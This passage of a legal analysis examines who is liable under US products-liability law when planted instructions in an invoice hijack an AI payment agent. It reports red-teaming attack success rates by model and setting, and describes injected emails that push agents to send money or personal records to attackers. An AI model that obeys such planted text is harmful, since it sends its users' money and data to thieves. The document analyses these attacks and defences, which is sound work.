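A bigger limitation is that Gray Swan fixed these attacks in advance, but a thief can reword an attack until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) reports that stronger attacks, adapted to each defence, got past published defences against prompt injection. Anthropic cites that paper when it warns that a good score against known attacks can create a false sense of security. For a harder test, Anthropic used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which learns from its failures. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 tries at each one. Gray Swan later built a stronger version, trained for longer on more varied attacks. Anthropic considers both versions more favourable to the attacker than real conditions, because a real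 attacker seldom knows the target's set-up and risks detection with every try.

The table gives Fable 5.1's results in each kind of test, as reported by Anthropic.

| Test | Tries | Without injection safeguards | With injection safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks, mixed tasks | 1 | 0.1% chance of success | not reported |
| Known attacks, mixed tasks | 15 | 1.0% chance of at least one success | not reported |
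| Coding, earlier Shade | 200 per scenario | 9.26% of tries; 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05% of tries; 18 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 per scenario | 56.87% of tries; 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80% of tries; 36 of 40 scenarios |
| Operating a computer by its screen | 200 per scenario | 0.07% of tries; 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of tries; 2 of 14 scenarios |
| Browsing the web | 10 per scenario | 2.64% of tries; 10 of 110 scenarios | 0% of tries; 0 of 110 scenarios |

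Both sides in a lawsuit could therefore quote accurate figures for the same model, one below 1 percent and the other above 50 percent. The relevant figure depends on the thief. Someone who emails one planted invoice to thousands of companies knows little about them and gets perhaps one try at each, so the low figures are more relevant. Someone who subscribes to P's software and practises on it before writing to D has most of the advantages that Gray Swan gave Shade.

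### Whether the weakness lies in the model

M would first point out that the same model can be safe in one setting and unsafe in another. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, resisted all 200 hijacking attempts in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat. When the same model worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the breach rate was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. M would say that the weakness therefore comes from how the model is integrated, which P decided. Many security researchers hold that builders should treat any model as untrusted and put the limits in the surrounding software, so M could argue that P ignored accepted practice.

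The claimant would reply that the setting cannot explain differences between models in the same setting. Gray Swan gave the models the same scenarios, except that Qwen 3.8 skipped the tasks done through a screen. After fifteen tries, attackers' success rates ranged from 1 percent against Fable 5.1 to 24 percent or more against most models from other companies. The evidence on which settings are dangerous is also mixed. Opus 4.6 was weak when it worked through a screen and strong in the coding test. But against Shade, Fable 5.1 did worst in coding, and almost no attacks succeeded on the screen. Against Gray Swan's known attacks, Fable 5.1 was also weakest on the screen, where attackers succeeded 4.1 percent of the time after fifteen tries, compared with 0.3 percent in coding. Because the results vary with both the model and the attack, M could not easily show that a given use is dangerous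 whichever model P picks.

Two older California cases, both discussed in *Johnson*, support the claimant on the law. In one, the California Supreme Court held that the makers of windows for mass-produced homes could be strictly liable even though other firms had installed the windows, because the question was whether the defect existed when the windows left the makers' control. In the other, a tyre maker won because the part that failed was a valve stem that someone had attached after the tyre left its factory. P did not add the weakness to M's model, and P's instructions did not change the model itself. On this premise the claimant has the stronger argument, although M can still argue that the weakness was harmless until P connected the model to a bank account.

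Fable 5.1's coding results are also harder to interpret because an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered some of the requests. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that look for requests that might help someone hack a computer or make a biological weapon, and these can hand a request over to Opus 4.8. In the test with the earlier Shade, Opus 4.8 answered 95 percent of the requests that received a valid response. Attacks succeeded against 9.77 percent of the requests it answered and against none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. With the stronger Shade, every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijacking.

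The diverted requests may have contained more dangerous attacks than the others, so the two models' results are not directly comparable. In Gray Swan's test with known attacks, the models did about equally well. But if M's service had swapped models this way during D's payment run, the swap would have been M's design decision, and P would have had no part in it.

### Whether a safer design was available

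M would argue that the weakness is inseparable from what makes a language model useful, its ability to follow instructions that arrive as text. *Johnson* quotes an old illustration by the California judge Roger Traynor, in which a bottling company is liable for a decomposing mouse in the bottle but not for what the sugar does to the customer's teeth. M would compare obeying text to the sugar, and would cite the laboratories' own statements as proof that nobody has found a way to remove it.

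But under the Restatement, a claimant need only show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the published success rate of known attacks on a single try fell from 0.6 to 0.1 percent, while the newer model did better on most of Anthropic's capability tests. If M's model was among those that failed 24 to 53 percent of the time after fifteen tries, the claimant could point to several models on the market that failed far less often.

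M would have a stronger answer if the claimant compared it with a safer but less capable model. The same problem arises between models from one company. In the coding test with the earlier version of Shade, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 0.3 percent of tries, against 9.26 percent for Fable 5.1. A customer who needs Fable's abilities does not want Sonnet instead, so a claimant would have to show that someone could have combined Fable's abilities with Sonnet's resistance to attack.

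The date of the comparison matters too, because a model can score worse without changing. The Decoder reported that attackers given fifteen tries succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0 percent of cases, but in September Anthropic reported 4.8 percent for the same model. In the meantime the reported test had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Anthropic had changed some of the testing conditions. For published weights, the fair comparison is with what was possible when the developer released them. A developer keeps control of a model it hosts, so a claimant could argue that the relevant date is the day of the theft, and that M should have replaced the model by then.

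Some of the best results come from safeguards outside the model. Anthropic's browser product checks incoming content for planted instructions and can also screen each action before the agent takes it. With both checks on, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in the 110 browsing scenarios. Without them, attacks succeeded in ten, but Anthropic does not sell the browser product that way. The zero result is therefore for a finished product, and a firm that buys only access to a model and builds its own agent may have neither check. If M had such checks and kept them for its own agents, D could say that M should have built them into the service it sold to P. M would reply that P could have added its own.

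P had other precautions available, and they do not depend on the model resisting anything:

- **Separating trusted from untrusted text.** One copy of the model reads the invoice and may return only fixed fields, such as the supplier's name, the amount and the account number. A second copy, which never sees the invoice's wording, decides what to do with those fields under D's instructions. The thief can still supply a false account number, so the software must also compare it with accounts that D has approved. The price is that a person has to deal with any invoice that comes with an unusual request.
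- **Narrow permissions.** Taking away the accounts agent's power to delete files or export records would cost D little. An assistant meant to handle any office task would lose much more.
- **Human confirmation.** A hold on large payments works only if the clerk notices that something is wrong. It costs staff time, and clerks who approve dozens of payments a day may stop reading them.

The risk-benefit test requires measuring both what each precaution prevents and how much it reduces usefulness, and the published evidence is much better on prevention. Anthropic's tables show how far its checks for planted text reduced successful attacks, but not how often they interrupted legitimate work. There is some evidence of lost usefulness for the separate classifiers that look for hacking and biological weapons. In Gray Swan's test, about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs went to the older model, and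 Anthropic accepts that the classifiers block some harmless requests. An expert for D would have to run a few thousand ordinary invoices through each design and count the mistakes and delays. That experiment is manageable for a payment hold in P's software. Showing that M could have trained a different model without making it worse at other tasks would take much more work, so the claimant's case on this premise is easier against P.

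### Whether the safer design would have prevented the loss

No model resists every attack, so M can argue that a safer model might also have sent the money. A claimant can partly rebut this with published attack success rates. Suppose a certain kind of attack succeeds against M's model at rate *r* and against a safer model at rate *s*. Then at most *s*/*r* of the attacks that beat M's model would also have beaten the safer one, so the chance that the safer model would have stopped the theft is at least 1 − *s*/*r*. A civil claimant normally has to show that this is more likely than not, and the rates alone are enough when *s* is less than half of *r*.

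If M's model had Gemini 3.7 Flash's rate of 9.2 percent and the alternative had Fable 5.1's 1.0 percent, the chance of prevention would be at least 89 percent. If M's model were Fable 5 and the alternative were Fable 5.1, the coding test with the earlier Shade would help D far less. The rates in that test were 9.70 and 9.26 percent, so D could show only that the chance of prevention was at least about 5 percent. The true chance could be higher, because the models may fall for different attacks, but D would need other evidence to prove it.

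The claimant's position is weaker if the thief could try repeatedly. Against the stronger Shade, Anthropic's checks reduced successful tries on Fable 5.1 from 56.87 to 12.80 percent. If a thief succeeded in a single try without the checks, there is therefore at least a 77 percent chance that the checks would have prevented the theft. But when the attacker had 200 tries at each of the 40 scenarios, it succeeded at least once in 36 of them with the checks and 38 without. The checks would probably have made no difference against a thief that persistent.

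D can repeat the event, which the victim of an industrial accident can seldom do. If the invoice is still in D's mailbox and P's logs show what the agent received, an expert can put the same text through M's model and through the alternative hundreds of times and compare the results. When M hosts the model, however, only M can run the version that was in use that day, and M may have retired it. A claimant's lawyer would want to ask M, soon after the theft, to preserve that version.

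M would also point to the payment hold that P could have provided. That does not clear M, because a loss can have more than one cause. A better model would have ignored the planted instruction and avoided all three losses, which the hold would not have done.

### Is a model a raw material?

M could argue that the design tests don't apply to its model at all. Under comment c to section 5, a basic raw material such as sand, gravel or kerosene "cannot be defectively designed", and the firm that puts it to an unsuitable use is responsible for that choice. M would say a general-purpose model is similar, since customers use it for translation, tutoring and thousands of other tasks, most of which don't involve a bank account.

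The case that best supports this view is the California Court of Appeal's *Artiglio v. General Electric Co* (1998). General Electric sold silicone compounds in bulk to McGhan, which made them into breast implants. General Electric also made related materials for bed pads, circuit boards and food additives, and in its shipping documents it told buyers to test the material for their own purposes. Women with implants sued General Electric for negligently failing to pass on what it knew about silicone in medical devices, and lost.

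As *Webb* summarises the decision, the supplier of a raw material owes no duty of care to the finished product's consumers if the material is not inherently dangerous, the supplier sells it in bulk to a sophisticated buyer, the buyer substantially changes it in manufacturing, and the supplier has a limited role in creating the finished product.

M meets some of these conditions. P is a software company and probably counts as a sophisticated buyer, and M played only a small part in building the accounts agent. But P did not substantially change the model, because it only sent it instructions. M also can't rely on the condition that the material is not inherently dangerous if the claimant can prove a defect. The Supreme Court of California treats that condition as the counterpart of the component rule's requirement that the part be sound, so M would have to win the argument about defect before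 it could use the silicone case. Moreover, that case concerned warnings, and the court did not decide whether silicone was badly designed.

*Johnson* shows how a raw material can be defective. U.S. Steel sold raffinate, a residue from processing coal, to a company that bottled it as Liquid Wrench, a solvent for loosening rusted bolts. Tests had found that the raffinate contained 1 to 14 percent benzene, which causes leukaemia. David Johnson, a mechanic who had used the solvent almost daily in the 1970s, developed leukaemia. The trial judge ruled for U.S. Steel because no earlier decision had found raffinate inherently defective. The Court of Appeal reversed because whether raffinate was defective was a question of fact, and U.S. Steel had produced no evidence on it.

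The California Court of Appeal identified two features of cases in which raw materials were defective. The material is harmful in itself and remains unchanged in the finished product, and it makes that product less safe than ordinary consumers expect. Asbestos has both features, but sulphuric acid that a manufacturer had substantially altered to make drain cleaner did not have both. A model inside an agent is closer to the raffinate, which made up about 90 percent of the solvent, than to the acid, because the model's weakness to planted text passes unchanged into whatever P builds.

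The comparison with sand also fails because nobody decides how sand behaves, while a developer chooses the training material, rewards some responses over others and measures how often each version follows planted instructions. The Court of Appeal had warned in an earlier case against reading the word "design" too literally, even for asbestos, which a miner only digs up and separates, and the word fits a trained model much more easily than it fits asbestos.

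Only M's point about use survives. Planted text is dangerous only when the model reads material from strangers, and the danger becomes serious when the model can also spend money or delete files. M could argue that combining those powers was P's unsuitable use of a generally safe material. That would be persuasive if M sold its model for drafting letters and said nothing about agents, but it is a poor argument for a developer that advertises its model for agents and tests it, as Anthropic does, on attacks that aim to cause unintended payments.

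### The hackable Jeep

Four car buyers have already sued both a carmaker, FCA (formerly Chrysler), and its supplier Harman over a part that an attacker could exploit, saying they had paid too much for their vehicles. In 2015 *Wired* magazine described how researchers had hacked a Jeep Cherokee while one of the magazine's journalists was driving it. They got in through Uconnect, a phone, navigation and entertainment unit that Harman made and FCA installed. FCA recalled the affected cars and supplied a free software update, which federal regulators judged to have removed the weakness.

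The buyers' complaint in *Flynn et al v. FCA US LLC et al* (2020), in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Illinois, had much the same structure as a claim over a hijacked agent. They alleged that Harman's unit was too easy to hack, that the car's central computer did nothing to contain a hacker who got in through the unit, and that the system could not take security updates quickly. In 2018 a judge allowed buyers from three states to proceed as groups against FCA, but only the Michigan group could proceed against Harman.

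Neither company had to defend the design at trial. In March 2020 a new judge, Staci Yandle, dismissed the case because the buyers lacked standing, meaning they had not suffered a concrete injury that a federal court could hear. Nobody had hacked a car outside the researchers' controlled test, and the buyers had not shown that their cars had lost value. A federal appeals court affirmed in 2022 because the buyers still relied on allegations when they needed evidence that they had overpaid (Justia, *Flynn v. FCA US LLC*, 2022).

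Judge Yandle's remarks about defects would still be useful to M. The buyers' expert had proposed secure gateways, intrusion detection and dividing the car's internal network into six sections instead of two, but had conceded that "vulnerabilities happen". The judge reasoned that any product could in theory be safer, and that a weakness which had never shown itself in a customer's car did not make the system defective. M would rely on the first point. D would answer that the second does not apply, because a thief did exploit the weakness in its agent and took $400,000. C can make the same argument about its $90,000, so neither D nor C faces the problem that defeated the car buyers.

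The expert's proposals also concerned the car at least as much as the unit, which suggests that the assembler may be responsible for much of the safer design even in a case about a hackable part. FCA fixed the Jeep's weakness with a single update, which would have been good evidence at trial that a safer design had been possible from the start. M has no such update, so D would have to prove that a safer model was possible by comparing failure rates.

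## When a supplier may leave the warning to its buyer

A developer can be liable under section 5 even if nobody could have designed its model better, because a missing warning is also a defect. The Supreme Court of California noted in *Webb*, the asbestos case, that this holds even for a dangerous raw material that nobody designed. D could therefore claim that M knew planted text could take control of its model and never told D. M dealt only with P, so it will answer with the sophisticated-intermediary rule. That rule lets a supplier meet its duty to warn end users by warning a knowledgeable buyer, or selling to one, if it reasonably relies on that buyer to warn them.

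### The rule and its neighbours

The rule grew out of comments to two Restatement sections. Section 388 of the second Restatement of Torts, from 1965, requires anyone who supplies an article likely to be dangerous in use to take reasonable care to inform the people who will use it. The duty does not apply if the supplier has reason to believe they will see the danger for themselves. Comment n deals with articles that reach their users through somebody else. Telling that person is only a means of informing the users, so the supplier needs "a reasonable assurance that the information will reach those whose safety depends" on it. Relying on an ordinary buyer to pass on the warning is reasonable when uninformed use would cause only trivial harm. It is less reasonable when the supplier knows the buyer is careless, or when the buyer would lose money by passing the warning on. If the danger is very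 great, even a careful buyer may not be enough, and the supplier may have to put a label on the article.

Comment i to section 2 of the 1998 Restatement on products liability sets a single standard, reasonableness in the circumstances. It names three factors, which are how grave the risk is, how likely the intermediary is to pass the information on, and whether a direct warning to the user would be feasible and effective. In *Humble Sand & Gravel, Inc. v. Gomez*, a 2004 Texas Supreme Court decision, Justice Hecht observed that the drafters did not intend to change the substance of comment n, and that a court must weigh the factors against each other rather than count them. Utah's Supreme Court adopted the same standard in 2021, according to the American Law Institute's *The Institute in the Courts* (2022).

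Three related rules also excuse a supplier from warning, and the California judges called the terminology "notoriously confusing". Under the obvious-danger rule, a supplier does not have to warn of a danger that everyone knows about. A California court applied this rule to a slingshot after a child's shot injured someone's eye.

The sophisticated-user rule extends this to dangers that are obvious only to a trade. In the California Supreme Court's *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), a certified air-conditioning technician blamed the scarring of his lungs on phosgene, a poisonous gas that can form when refrigerant is heated. He had heated pipes that still contained refrigerant. Technicians had generally known of the danger since 1931. Johnson had received the safety data sheets and read some of them, but said he had not understood that he should avoid heating the refrigerant. The court ruled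 against him because a maker need not warn a trained person of a risk that the trade generally knows, whether or not that person remembers it. It reasoned that a seller cannot find out which technicians have forgotten what their manuals said, and that needless warnings teach people to ignore all warnings.

The learned-intermediary rule mainly concerns prescription drugs, whose makers may warn the doctor instead of the patient. Hecht explained that the rule exists because the warning is better coming from a physician, not because companies cannot reach patients.

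The sophisticated-user rule applies where the injured person should have known of the danger. The sophisticated-intermediary rule applies where the buyer knew but the injured person may not have, so the supplier also needs a reason to expect that the buyer's knowledge will protect that person. In the invented case, P sold directly to D and could argue that D should have known. M supplied D only through P, so it needs the intermediary rule.

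### Asbestos in the pipe

In the 1970s, Special Electric brokered sales of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, from a South African mine to Johns-Manville, the largest American maker of asbestos products. Special Electric earned a commission and never handled the material. Johns-Manville had a research department and its own asbestos mine in Quebec, and had known of health hazards from asbestos since the 1930s. One of its plants made cement pipe from a recipe that did not call for crocidolite, but the plant recycled broken products into the mix, so traces got into the pipe.

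William Webb handled that pipe between 1969 and 1979 as a warehouseman and driver for a supply company. The pipe shed dust and carried no warning. He was diagnosed in 2011 with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer caused by inhaling asbestos. A jury found Special Electric liable for failing to warn, but not for a defective design. It assigned 49 percent of the fault to Johns-Manville, 18 percent to Special Electric and 33 percent to others. *California adopts sophisticated intermediary doctrine* (La Fetra, 2016) puts the award against Special Electric at $900,000. La Fetra's organisation, the Pacific Legal Foundation, had filed a brief supporting the company.

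The trial judge set the verdict aside. The Supreme Court of California restored it, but in doing so adopted the sophisticated-intermediary rule for the state. A supplier that relies on the rule has to prove two elements:

1. It gave its immediate buyer an adequate warning, or it sold to a buyer that it knew was aware, or should have been aware, of the specific danger.
2. It actually relied on that buyer to warn the people downstream, and its reliance was reasonable.

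In most cases, the supplier must actually have warned the buyer. The buyer's own expertise can replace a warning only if the buyer knew the product so well that it would have learned nothing new from one.

The jury usually decides whether reliance was reasonable. The court in *Webb* explained the three factors in comment i. A supplier of something extremely dangerous may have to ask how its buyer warns people. The buyer's reputation, its ability to communicate and any commercial reason to keep quiet also matter. A buyer's own legal duty to warn helps the supplier, because people may generally presume that others will obey the law, but the supplier cannot ignore facts suggesting that the buyer won't. The maker of a packaged product can warn users directly on the box, but a firm that ships a bulk chemical in tank trucks has no comparable way to reach the people who use the finished goods.

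Special Electric failed on both elements. Johns-Manville required warning labels on the bags, but a plant supervisor remembered that crocidolite bags had none until the early 1980s. Johns-Manville knew about asbestos in general, but there was no evidence that it knew how much more dangerous crocidolite was. At least one Special Electric salesman had told customers that crocidolite was safer than other kinds. On the second element, Special Electric never tried to show the jury that it relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone. A former Johns-Manville employee also testified that Johns-Manville had not warned even its own workers before the mid-1970s, so the jury could have found any such reliance unjustified.

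### When the buyer only should have known

All seven justices agreed that the verdict should stand, but they split five to two over the first element. Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye, joined by Justice Chin, would have required the supplier either to warn its buyer or to know that the buyer actually understood the danger. The majority drew its "should have been aware" standard mainly from the opinion in the air-conditioning case, which Chin had written.

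Cantil-Sakauye argued that the earlier reasoning did not apply because a manufacturer cannot know what each technician has forgotten, while a supplier deals with its buyer directly and can put a warning in the offer, the contract or the packaging at almost no cost. If a supplier may assume that its buyer knows of the danger, the buyer may assume the same about the next firm, and nobody in the chain gives a warning. She also doubted the majority's view that suppliers of raw materials probably cannot reach the people who use finished products, because the newest case it cited on that point was fifteen years old and information technology had changed since.

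Her argument is even stronger for AI than for asbestos. A developer that hosts its model can write to every direct customer on the day it learns of a new attack, so it has little excuse for guessing what they know. In California, though, the majority's standard is the law. A developer that said nothing to an expert platform could still meet the first element by proving that it knew of the platform's expertise in this particular danger.

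### What vendors tell their customers

The large developers admit that nobody has solved prompt injection, and they also tell customers what it can do. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes attempts to trick agents into costly actions. OpenAI compares injection to online scams when discussing the agent in its Atlas browser. OpenAI's guidance on designing agents includes a real attack that outside researchers reported in 2025, in which an email mixed routine office tasks with a claim that the reader's assistant had full authority to retrieve employee profiles and submit personal details to a supposed compliance system.

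Developers' documents also describe precautions. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* advises firms that build on its models to screen inputs, strengthen the system prompt (the standing instructions that a builder gives the model) and handle untrusted content from tools safely. *Building secure AI agents*, from Vercel, which supplies hosting and software to developers, says builders must design for the worst case, because there is no standard way to isolate input and anything the model sees can override its instructions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls agent security a responsibility shared among developers, deployers, tool providers and users. It accepts that developers still have work to do on prompt injection, and notes that they can anticipate how customers are likely to deploy their models. A member would therefore find it awkward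 to argue that it had not foreseen the use of its model in a payment agent.

A supplier's warning can be inadequate. Humble Sand & Gravel sold crushed flint, which workers fired at steel pipe to clean it. Raymond Gomez did this work for about six and a half years and developed silicosis, an incurable lung disease, from the dust. The company had copied a competitor's label, which said the product might injure health without proper protective equipment. Gomez's experts criticised the label because it did not mention that the disease could kill or specify a hood with its own air supply, so a worker might think a paper mask was enough.

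A notice that "AI agents can make mistakes, so use appropriate safeguards" would have the same two faults. An adequate warning to P's customers would have to explain that text in an invoice can cause the agent to send money to a thief, and name the precautions that work, such as holding payments to new accounts until a person approves them. Anthropic's page for builders names precautions, but it also describes Claude as "inherently resilient" to these attacks and presents the precautions as extra protection, which a claimant would quote as reassurance.

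Johns-Manville knew the general hazard of asbestos but perhaps not how dangerous crocidolite was. Similarly, any firm that builds agents in 2026 knows that injection exists, but it may not know that the model it bought fails several times as often as rival models, or is much weaker in one setting than in another. M has the stronger defence if it published its attack success rates for the kind of work P's software does. The Atlas update raises the same problem, because OpenAI's own automated testing had uncovered a new class of attacks. Even sophisticated customers cannot be expert in such attacks until the developer tells them about the discovery.

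### Whether M could rely on P

If M gave P a clear warning and a list of precautions, it has met the first element, but it must still prove that it actually relied on P to warn customers such as D. It would help if M had asked platforms to tell their customers about injection, or if M's staff had discussed with P what D's approval screen should say. A public web page that M wrote for programmers proves less, because it does not show that M considered the platforms' customers.

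It would be reasonable for M to rely on P to warn D for several reasons. P has its own duty to warn its buyers. P also controls the screen where D connects a bank account, which is the best place for a warning, while M may not know that D exists. The gravity of the risk is harder to assess, because theft is less serious than cancer but losing $400,000 could close a small business.

P's incentives count against M. A platform that advertises an agent to pay invoices unattended has a reason to say little about the risk that an invoice could hijack it, and comment n describes almost exactly this situation. MindStudio, which sells a tool for building agents, tells readers that new injection attacks still trigger refusals when their intent conflicts with Claude's values. That describes how the model tends to behave, but a customer could easily take it for a guarantee. If M knew that P was telling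 customers its agent could not be hijacked, M could no longer leave the warning to P.

In Texas, by contrast, Hecht held that a court should look at the whole industry, because a supplier cannot investigate how careful every customer is. Blasting companies had long known that silica dust could kill, so flint suppliers had no duty to warn them. But a 1974 survey of some 400 businesses found their breathing equipment "generally deplorable", and employers widely ignored the federal safety rules. The suppliers' duty to warn the workers depended on whether labels on bags would generally have reached those workers and done any good. The evidence did not settle that, so the court set aside a judgment of about $2 million and ordered a new trial, with the burden of proof on the supplier.

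On that approach, M would have to show that developers' warnings generally do not reach platforms' customers or do not change what those customers do. The flint industry's record could both help and hurt M. If platforms as a group knew about injection and still shipped payment agents with no approval step, more warnings to them might have achieved little, but developers could not claim to have trusted the platforms.

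P cannot use the intermediary rule against D, because no firm stood between them. It has to show that it warned D adequately or that D should have known already. The test would be what businesses like D generally know. The California Supreme Court measures that knowledge at the date of the injury, so P's argument gets stronger as these attacks become better known. D's bookkeepers surely know that criminals send false invoices, but they may not know that an invoice can contain instructions that the software reading it will follow. Hecht cited an earlier Texas case in which the general health risks of smoking were common knowledge but the risk of addiction was not, because the tobacco industry still disputed it. D could argue that accounts staff likewise know that AI makes mistakes, but not that a stranger can control it.

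The lack of a better warning must also have affected what the buyer did. If D read a clear message about planted instructions and still switched off P's payment hold, better wording might not have changed its decision. But if P's only notice was on a security page that D's staff had no reason to open, D can plausibly say it would have kept the hold on had the warning been clearer.

### Three kinds of deployer

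M can most easily justify leaving the warning to its buyer when the buyer is a bank's engineering team. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* describes how Block, a financial company, used Claude to build an agent that lets non-technical staff access its data systems in ordinary language. Engineers who build such a system have to work from the developer's documentation, and a bank has security staff who follow new attacks. M could reasonably expect them to understand the danger and protect the bank's staff and customers from it. M would still have to disclose weaknesses that only its own tests had found, and its defence would be weaker if its sales staff had told the bank that prompt injection was no longer a concern.

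A ten-person firm that assembles an agent from menus, without writing code, buys from the company that runs the agent builder, which in turn buys from M. The builder company is expert enough for M to meet the first element. M's reliance on that company to warn its customers is more doubtful, since M can see that no-code tools are for people without technical knowledge, who depend entirely on what the tool tells them. The builder company itself has no intermediary to rely on, and it cannot seriously argue that a small firm's office manager should have known of the danger. It can easily show a warning when the customer connects a bank account.

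It also matters whether the buyer can act on that warning. An office manager can follow "Keep approval on for payments to accounts you have not paid before", but advice to strengthen the system prompt is useless to them. Where the precaution requires engineering, the builder company has to take it itself.

When a consumer buys a finished agent from its developer, the developer is the seller, and there is no intermediary to pass on a warning. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, a plain-language page for such users, describes a planted email that leads an agent to look for the user's bank statements and share them with the attacker. That is specific enough for a layperson to see what could go wrong. But few people read a help page before they connect their mailbox, and the developer could have put the same example on the connection screen. A developer might reply that users click through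 such screens without reading them. The California Supreme Court shared the worry about too many warnings, but it was excusing a failure to warn about dangers that a trade already knew, and most consumers do not know about this one.

### C, who cannot use a warning

C never used the agent. Even if M or P had told C that D's accounts agent might obey a stranger's email, C could not have changed the agent's permissions or turned on an approval step. At most it could have kept better copies of its files or taken its business elsewhere. The 3,000 people whose records the thief took are in much the same position.

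In *Persons v. Salomon North America, Inc* (1990), Justice Scotland dealt with a similar problem for the California Court of Appeal. Cathy Persons rented skis from a shop and wore her own boots, whose soft plastic stuck in Salomon's bindings unless it was lubricated. She injured her knee in a fall when the bindings did not release. Salomon had not warned her, but it had warned the shop and had taught ski technicians, through manuals and training courses, to recognise and treat such boots.

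A sticker on the binding would not have helped, because most skiers cannot tell one plastic from another. Persons's own expert admitted that he would have trouble picking out the boots in a shop. Scotland compared Persons to a small-plane passenger, who gains nothing from a notice about load limits because only the pilot can judge whether the plane is too heavy. Salomon could therefore rely on the shop to tell customers and to take the precautions, by treating the boots or refusing to rent the bindings. The appeals court upheld the jury's verdict for Salomon.

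In C's case, D is in the shop's position. M and P can argue that the sensible course was to warn D, who could limit what the agent was able to delete, rather than look for strangers whose files the agent might touch. That argument depends on how good the warning to D was. Salomon gave the shop a method for dealing with the risk, as well as telling it the risk existed. If P told D nothing, or only that AI can make mistakes, P had no basis for relying on D to protect anyone.

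C's difficulty is showing that P owed it any duty. Comment n mentions people "in the vicinity" of a product's use as well as its users, and the Utah court counted a boat's passenger as an ultimate user. The driver, who was not wearing a safety cord that would have stopped the engine, had gone overboard with the passenger, and the propeller struck the passenger. But that passenger was on the boat, whereas C only had files with a company that used an agent. C would do better to argue that P should have warned D, and that D would then have saved C's files, than that P should have warned C.

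### A defence to one kind of claim

M could still be liable even if it defeats every warning claim, because the sophisticated-intermediary rule is a defense only to claims that someone should have given more warning. After losing to American Standard, William Johnson pursued the makers of the refrigerant. He dropped his earlier claims and alleged that the refrigerant was badly designed, since safer ones existed, and that the makers had broken the law on safety data sheets. The trial judge dismissed both claims because Johnson was a sophisticated user.

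In *Johnson v. Honeywell International Inc*, Justice Armstrong (2009) agreed about the data sheets, which were another form of warning, but saw "no logical reason" to apply a defence about the need for warnings to the design claim, which did not concern them. The refrigerant makers did not try to defend applying it there. The case was about the sophisticated-user rule, and the *Webb* judges later took no position on design, but the reasoning fits the intermediary rule just as well, because warning a platform that a model follows strangers' instructions does not make the model any less likely to follow them.

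The design claim is also easier to bring in California than under the Restatement. Under the state rule repeated in Armstrong, a claimant who relies on the risk-benefit test need only show that the design caused the injury. The maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. M would therefore have to produce the evidence about safer training and lost usefulness that D would otherwise struggle to collect.

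M might also borrow the refrigerant makers' argument from comment k to section 402A of the second Restatement. Comment k protects sellers of products that nobody yet knows how to make safe, such as the early rabies vaccine, which often had serious side effects but prevented certain death. M could again argue that nobody yet knows how to remove the weakness. But Armstrong declined to extend the protection to refrigerant on such limited evidence, and California courts have applied it overwhelmingly to drugs, vaccines, blood and medical devices. It also covers only sellers who gave proper directions and warnings, so a developer that had not warned of injection could not use it.

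## Which losses tort law compensates when software fails

The design and warning claims described so far depend on a model or agent being a "product", because the Restatement's rules on defects and part makers cover only products. They also depend on the claimant having suffered a kind of loss that tort law compensates. If the model or agent is not a product, the claimant can still sue for negligence. But a claimant whose loss is purely financial usually cannot recover in tort, whether for a defective product or for negligence, however bad the software was.

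### Whether an agent is a product

Section 19 of the Restatement on products liability defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, are products if their distribution and use are similar enough. Services are not products, even when sold commercially. P never receives a copy of M's model, so M would argue that it sells a service, much as a translation bureau does.

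The exception for services grew out of judges' reluctance to hold professionals strictly liable. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, lists doctors, accountants, engineers and architects among those it has protected. They exercise judgment for a particular client, so the natural question is whether they took care. Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, argues that courts should ask whether the reasons for strict liability apply to software, not whether software is tangible. Under the Restatement, courts should look to those reasons when the definition of a product gives no clear answer. The reasons include mass production, the difficulty of proving carelessness inside a factory, and the maker's ability to spread a loss across all its buyers. An Ohio court applied this approach in holding that a one-off swimming pool was not a product, because its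 builder had no mass of buyers among whom to spread the cost.

The Restatement similarly treats mass-market software as a good and custom software as a service. M's model therefore looks like a product, because thousands of customers use the same one, and so does a standard accounts agent that P sells to everybody. Sharkey thinks an agent that a developer has trained further on one law firm's documents may be closer to a service. If a developer sends its engineers to build an agent for one customer, it is more likely to have participated in the design, which counts towards liability under section 5. But the agent also looks more like a custom service, to which section 5 does not apply, so the customer might have to prove that the engineers were careless.

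M could also argue that its model produces speech. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a federal appeals court dismissed product claims by readers who fell ill after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to pick wild mushrooms. The court held that a book's paper and print may be a product but its ideas are not. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them directly, like an instrument. A chatbot that misidentifies a mushroom is hard to place between the two. D's agent is closer to the charts, because its order to a bank to send $400,000 operates the bank's software directly and nobody reads it for its ideas.

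### What American courts have decided

Trial judges have disagreed about whether software is a product, often in cases about social media. In 2023 a California state court held that social media platforms were not products, partly because every user has a different experience of them. The same year a federal judge in California asked whether each feature of the platforms was more like a physical object or an idea, and let product claims over several features proceed. A Florida state court treated Lyft's driver app as a product in a case where a Lyft driver hit a pedestrian. The federal judge in the Character.AI lawsuit accepted product claims about the app's design but not about the ideas its characters expressed.

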